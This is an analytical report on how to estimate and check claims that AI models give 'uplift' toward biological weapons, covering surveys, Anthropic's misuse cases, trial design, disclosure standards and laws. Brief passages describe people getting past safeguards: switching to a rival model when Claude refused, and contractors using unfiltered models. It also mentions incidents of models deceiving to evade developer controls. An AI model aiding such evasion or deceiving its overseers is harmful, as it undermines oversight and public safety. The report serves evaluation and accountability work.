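Parry and colleagues also asked people what they would believe after a different result. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. These estimates are roughly what we would expect if a third of the outbreak risk rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest stayed the same. That split seems plausible, since the outbreaks include laboratory accidents and attacks by experts.

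*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an earlier survey, found a larger change in experts' risk estimates in response to a different kind of evidence. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their answers aren't directly comparable. But novices in the trial gained little from models that already outscored most virologists, which is a reason to doubt that strong test results should raise the estimate so much.

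Most forecasters expected slow progress after the trial. Their median prediction for the success rate with AI was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

All these outbreak figures are opinions, and no one can check a 0.2% forecast from what happens in a single year. They are most useful for showing how much a trial result changes people's estimates. A surprising result from the largest trial of its kind lowered the median estimate by a third, but most people's estimates didn't fall.

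### Evidence from real misuse

Developers can also look at what people do with released models. Anthropic's threat report describes five cases of biological research that it considered potentially dangerous:

- Researchers sought help with a grant application for work at a military institute on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests.
- A scientist spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with two of Anthropic's weaker models.
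- A customer of an unauthorized reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, in about an hour.
- Two researchers in state-supported programs used Claude in separate projects to analyze or redesign toxins.

These cases show that scientists go to some trouble to use AI for research that could also serve weapons, but not that anyone was trying to make a weapon. Anthropic says it doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm, and it doesn't treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, who says it isn't possible to determine what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons program. Another expert told Gounder that legitimate researchers might simply have been getting around the rules that block Claude in their countries.

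The cases are even weaker evidence about uplift, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got limited, mostly clerical help, but it based this on reading the conversations, with no comparison. The poxvirus application took an hour with Claude. A specialist might have written it alone in a week, and the experiments it proposed would take just as long either way.

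The cases also aren't a representative sample, because Anthropic chose notable examples from the activity it had detected. People who hide their purpose well may never appear in such a report. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives some idea of how common such use is, but it doesn't measure how many attacks were attempted.

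### Getting closer to the counterfactual

Investigators could compare a group's results before and after it started using AI. For hackers, they could count how many victims the group reached each month and how long each intrusion took. If the group's results improved sharply while those of similar groups without AI stayed the same, that would be fairly good evidence of uplift. The evidence would be weaker if the group had also hired people or bought new tools at the same time. Biological projects are too rare and too slow for this method to work well.

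Safety filters offer another comparison. If a filter scores requests and blocks those above a cutoff, users whose requests score just above and just below it should be similar, almost as if they had been assigned help at random. Researchers could compare how far their projects progressed. But a developer rarely learns how a project ends, and blocked users can go elsewhere. In the chikungunya case, the operators of the platform that the researchers used switched to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Comparing blocked and unblocked users would then measure how much Claude helps beyond what a rival model provides, not how much AI helps in total.

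Researchers could also recreate a case as a trial. They could ask virologists to write a grant application on a harmless subject, assign some of them at random to use Opus 5, and have reviewers score the applications without knowing who used it. This would show how much time the model saves and whether it improves the plan, but not whether the proposed experiments would work.

Using such a trial to interpret a real case would require knowing how skilled the person was to begin with. Koblentz would examine a scientist's publications, institution and funding to judge whether the work belonged to a weapons program. The same records could help show what the scientist could do before using AI. Estimating uplift in a real case would probably require both the conversations, which developers have, and knowledge of what happened in the laboratory, which governments are more likely to have.

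## Checking a developer's claim from outside

AI developers hold most of the evidence about how much their models help people do harm. They recruit the study participants, keep the transcripts and decide what to publish. How well an outsider can check an uplift claim therefore depends on how much the developer has shared, and with whom.

### Five levels of checkability

| What the developer or researchers provide | What an outsider can check | Example from 2025 or 2026 |
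|---|---|---|
| A bare assertion | Whether it fits other evidence | Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" |
| Numbers without methods | Whether the numbers agree with each other | Anthropic staff produce four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview |
| Methods without materials | Whether the design could support the conclusion | Claude Opus 4 raised scores 2.53-fold in a weapons-planning trial |
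| A review by a third party with non-public data | How independent the reviewer was, and what it saw | METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research |
| An independent trial | The design, the analysis and sometimes the data | Active Site's laboratory trial with 153 novices |

The order reflects how easily outsiders can check a claim, not how likely it is to be true. The assertion about Fable 5 may well be right, while Active Site's trial, though open, couldn't rule out a doubling of novices' success. Different claims in one document can also belong at different levels. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but that review gives no support to the report's conclusions about biological weapons.

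Even a trial run by an outside group is only partly independent. An industry body helped fund Active Site's trial, and the researchers probably needed the developers' cooperation to use models without safety classifiers.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes three ways other researchers can test a published trial: rerunning the same analysis on the same data, trying a different reasonable analysis, and repeating the study with new people. Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a study will pass the others. In a large project in the social and behavioral sciences, 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% came close to its numbers. When researchers repeated studies with new participants, the effects were typically less than half as large as in the originals.

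When Rodriguez and colleagues reanalyzed Active Site's transcripts, the number of novices thought to have a workable plan for assembling DNA fell by roughly half. Nobody could do the same for most developers' trials, because the transcripts aren't available.

### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of seven companies listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Such comparisons cover only what companies publish, so a company listed as "None" could have run a trial privately.

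Companies publish more about benchmarks, and the STREAM standard can be used to judge how well they report them. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, of which at most 23 apply to any one test. The criteria include whether the developer gives a sample question, identifies the exact model version, reports how much graders agreed, and states which result would have changed its conclusion. STREAM judges only the reporting, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully. Its first version covers uplift trials only in some preliminary advice in an appendix.

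*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. On each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the companies, so each company could improve its reports a good deal by copying the others.

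Missing details can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using an easier format with one correct answer per question. The equal scores suggested no progress, but when SecureBio, the group behind the test, later used the stricter format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind left out the human experts' scores, so readers could see that Gemini had improved but not that it already outperformed experts on some tests. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or just recall.

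None of the three companies met the other seven criteria. In particular, none fully described how it had prompted the models or said concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Anthropic has since specified some such results, for example the number of critical failures in a virus protocol that would rule out concern.

Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, so they were judging companies by their own standard, and they acknowledge that some of the scoring was subjective. Two of them scored most tests separately, and then all three resolved any disagreements. They also invited each company to object.

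A newer audit, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, covers the company's openness more broadly and scores it item by item. Anthropic got zero on naming the five products and services that supplied the most user data for training. Its system card described the training data only in broad categories. The audit's method would also suit uplift claims, because a narrow question can reveal a gap that readers could miss in a long document, but the audit itself doesn't measure how well Anthropic reports uplift.

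### The case for withholding details

A rubric for grading a weapons plan also lists what a good plan contains, and a list of participants' fatal errors would show an attacker what to avoid. Publishing such details might also draw attention to a method that attackers had overlooked. For these reasons, McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers should leave out sensitive details. They recommend that the developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement alongside the results.

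This answers the security objection, but developers also withhold information for other reasons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. Anthropic explains that the full version contains information that could help threat actors, proprietary company information and preliminary analyses. Only the first is a security reason. Unless a developer gives the reason for each omission, readers can't tell how much it has withheld for security rather than convenience.

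Much of the information a reader needs to check a developer's claim would not help anyone build a weapon. This includes whether a trial assigned people at random, how often two graders agreed, and how many people in the control group used AI.

### Reviewers with access

METR (2026) received non-public material for its review of Anthropic's case on automated research. It accepted the company's conclusion but found the support for it inadequate. METR published both the original review and an updated version, each with an appendix on how it had worked and how the two versions differ. Readers can therefore see what METR changed after first publication.

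For biological risk, the closest equivalent is SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report. The SecureBio report describes a form of review in which the assessor sees all the non-public data behind a company's conclusion, gets answers to follow-up questions, and publishes its own conclusion. Such a review can be much quicker than a trial because the assessor doesn't have to rerun any tests.

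SecureBio is well qualified for this work, but it helped develop several of the automated tests that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, a page in an unofficial online guide to that model's system card. People who helped write a test know its weaknesses well, but they may also be inclined to think it is good. A second reviewer who didn't work on the tests would help.

Reviewers without access can do much less. The outside researchers who assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 had only public evidence. They agreed with Anthropic that the model was probably below CB-2, the company's higher weapons threshold, but criticized Anthropic for relying on the subjective judgments of so few experts. They also found no new automated test for this threshold since May, and warned that slow expert assessments may not keep up with stronger models.

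The researchers' greatest concern was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside groups a near-final version to test for other dangers, such as acting autonomously. The researchers' own agreement with Anthropic's conclusion doesn't replace such an assessment, because they could check whether the conclusion followed from the experts' findings as Anthropic described them, but not whether that description was complete.

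Reading a report before publication doesn't verify it either. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's September threat report before its release. He called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. But Koblentz saw no way to tell whether the same research was connected to a weapons program. The two disagree about what the scientists intended, which the scientists' conversations with Claude may not reveal to any reviewer.

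Anthropic also had a model review its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web reports that the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. In 24 minutes, the model produced a generally favorable review with three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One was that Anthropic had entirely blacked out an important incident that it could have described in general terms. A developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but only a reviewer with access to internal material can make that kind of criticism. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can now demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so by August.

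A good reviewer may still miss problems that the developer doesn't know about. In its February report, Anthropic overlooked the contractors who were using its models without biological filters. A reviewer who checked only the evidence behind that report would probably have missed them too. The company later said that finding this gap made it more likely that similar ones remained. Reviewers should therefore be free to ask about systems and users that a developer's report doesn't mention.

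### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to involve any. Developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety or national security, but they have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could include a false statement about uplift.

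New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it also relies on developers' published frameworks. Neither law requires an independent audit. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* goes further, but only for companies that sign it. They must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. They must also normally let qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless, for example, they can't find a suitable evaluator or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The code lists human uplift studies as a possible test but doesn't require them. The public may see only a summary of the report, so the regulator may be able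 to check claims that outsiders can't. METR (2025) has written an example safety framework, based mainly on the code, that developers can adapt.

Companies have also proposed rules. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a legal framework covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. The incidents it lists include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and models using deception to get around a developer's controls. Reports of such incidents are useful, but they come after something has gone wrong, and outsiders couldn't use them to judge whether a trial that found no uplift was sound.

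### Motives to understate and to overstate

A developer has a reason to understate uplift if a higher figure would delay a release or require expensive safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years. McCaslin and colleagues don't accuse AI companies of anything similar. An assessment can also mislead when the developer is honest. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that some safety assessments create a false sense of security because they use inadequate benchmarks and rely too much on the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop attackers.

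But a developer can also gain from overstating uplift. Calling a model dangerous advertises how capable it is, can strengthen the case for regulations that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, and offers some protection from blame if someone later misuses the model. A developer can also overstate uplift out of caution. Anthropic called its decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 precautionary, since it had not established that the model needed them.

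Which motive is stronger may depend on the threshold. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as if they had reached CB-1, its lower weapons threshold, so saying that another model has reached it changes little for the company. Placing a model above CB-2 would be a much bigger step, so readers should look harder at the evidence that a model is below it.

Knowing a developer's motives helps a reader decide which missing details to ask about, though it can't show whether a particular claim is true. If the developer claims that a model gives little help, the most important details are how well the participants used it and whether the control group had AI. If the developer claims that it gives a lot of help, the reader should ask whether the graders knew which participants had used the model, and how well the control group did.

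### Why independent trials are rare

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and, according to Righetti's post for METR, took four people's full attention for more than a year. They had to design and pilot laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 people before the eight weeks of sessions could begin. Developers usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release, which is too short for a trial on this scale.

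Righetti thinks money is less of an obstacle to running trials than it seems. Benchmarks are expensive too: he says LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test an estimated $0.4 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, unlike a trial, but it loses much of its value once models outscore experts, often within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little.

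A more precise trial would cost more. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% baseline with 90% power would take about 700 people in total with a one-sided test like Active Site's, or about 850 with the more common two-sided test. Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, the larger trial would cost about $9 million to $11 million. The true figure would probably be lower because some costs are fixed, and several companies or governments could share it.

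Righetti thinks people who can run such a study well, particularly its daily operations, are the scarcer resource. For example, someone has to teach novices to use new models and check hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice. He would like permanent teams to do this work so that each trial doesn't start from nothing.

He proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, separately from the release schedule, with each trial testing several companies' models together. Between trials, developers would keep running benchmarks on every release, and each new trial would show whether those benchmarks still give a good idea of how much the models help people. If the need became urgent, researchers could recruit continuously and give each new group of participants the latest models.

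Active Site took about six months to publish its results. At that pace, even if researchers ran a trial every six months, the newest published result would be between six and twelve months old. They could shorten this delay by publishing a brief summary of the main outcome as soon as they finished the analysis.

Righetti's plan also depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model on a company's servers gives dangerous help, the company can tighten its safeguards. It can't do that for a model whose weights people have downloaded, so such a model would need a trial before release. Even for other models, the plan could mean some months of higher risk, which may be tolerable only if misuse is unlikely. Safety filters have taken months to develop, so Righetti urges companies to build them before any trial shows they are needed, and to decide in advance which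 trial results would require them.

### A checklist applied to one claim

*Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 guidelines for trials of AI, intended for people judging a study as well as those designing one. It warns that a strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, a perfectly randomized trial with a meaningless score gives a reliable answer to the wrong question. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

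Some of the guidelines are poorly suited to dangerous subjects. One is that researchers should publish all their data and materials. Another is a suggestion to offer the control group access to the AI after the study, which in a weapons trial could mean giving more people a model without safeguards.

The table applies a shorter version of the guidelines to the claim that Claude Opus 4 gave a 2.53-fold uplift in weapons planning. It uses Anthropic's published figures and the Future of Life Institute's summary of the trial. "Not mentioned" means that the item doesn't appear in these sources, though Anthropic may still have done it.

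| What to check | The Opus 4 trial |
|---|---|
| Who took part? | Contractors from two named firms; level of biology training not mentioned |
| Which model, in what condition? | Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed |
| What did the control group have? | "Basic internet resources"; whether these included AI search answers not mentioned |
| Did chance decide who got the model? | Called a "controlled trial"; random assignment not mentioned |
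| Did the researchers register one main outcome in advance? | Not mentioned |
| How large an effect would matter, and why? | Fivefold, later given as 2.8-fold; reasoning not published |
| Were there enough people? | 8 to 10 per group, enough to detect only very large effects |
| Is there an effect size with a margin of error? | 63% (give or take 13 points) against 25%; no margin for the ratio itself |
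| Did anyone check who used AI, and how much? | Not mentioned |
| Were the graders independent, blinded and consistent? | Deloitte graded the plans; blinding and agreement not mentioned |
| Does the score measure what matters? | It measures a written plan; rubric and range of scores not published |
| Who had a stake in the result? | Anthropic ran the trial on its own model |
| Can anyone else check the data? | Not publicly; review by a third party not mentioned |

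With groups of ten and the conventional significance cutoff, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 1.3 standard deviations or more. That is far larger than the effects the guidelines suggest planning for. A large effect is plausible here, given the gap between the averages, but the trial is too small to measure its size precisely.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a one-sentence form for stating the result. In that form, the result would be roughly that, among contractors who had up to two days to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, those with an unguarded Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those with basic internet resources scored 25%. The recommended form also uses the word "caused", but readers need to know how Anthropic formed the groups before accepting that claim.

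Anthropic could supply most of the missing answers without revealing anything about weapons. The main exception is the rubric, which a reviewer with access could examine privately to see whether a plan that scores 63% is closer to working than one that scores 25%.
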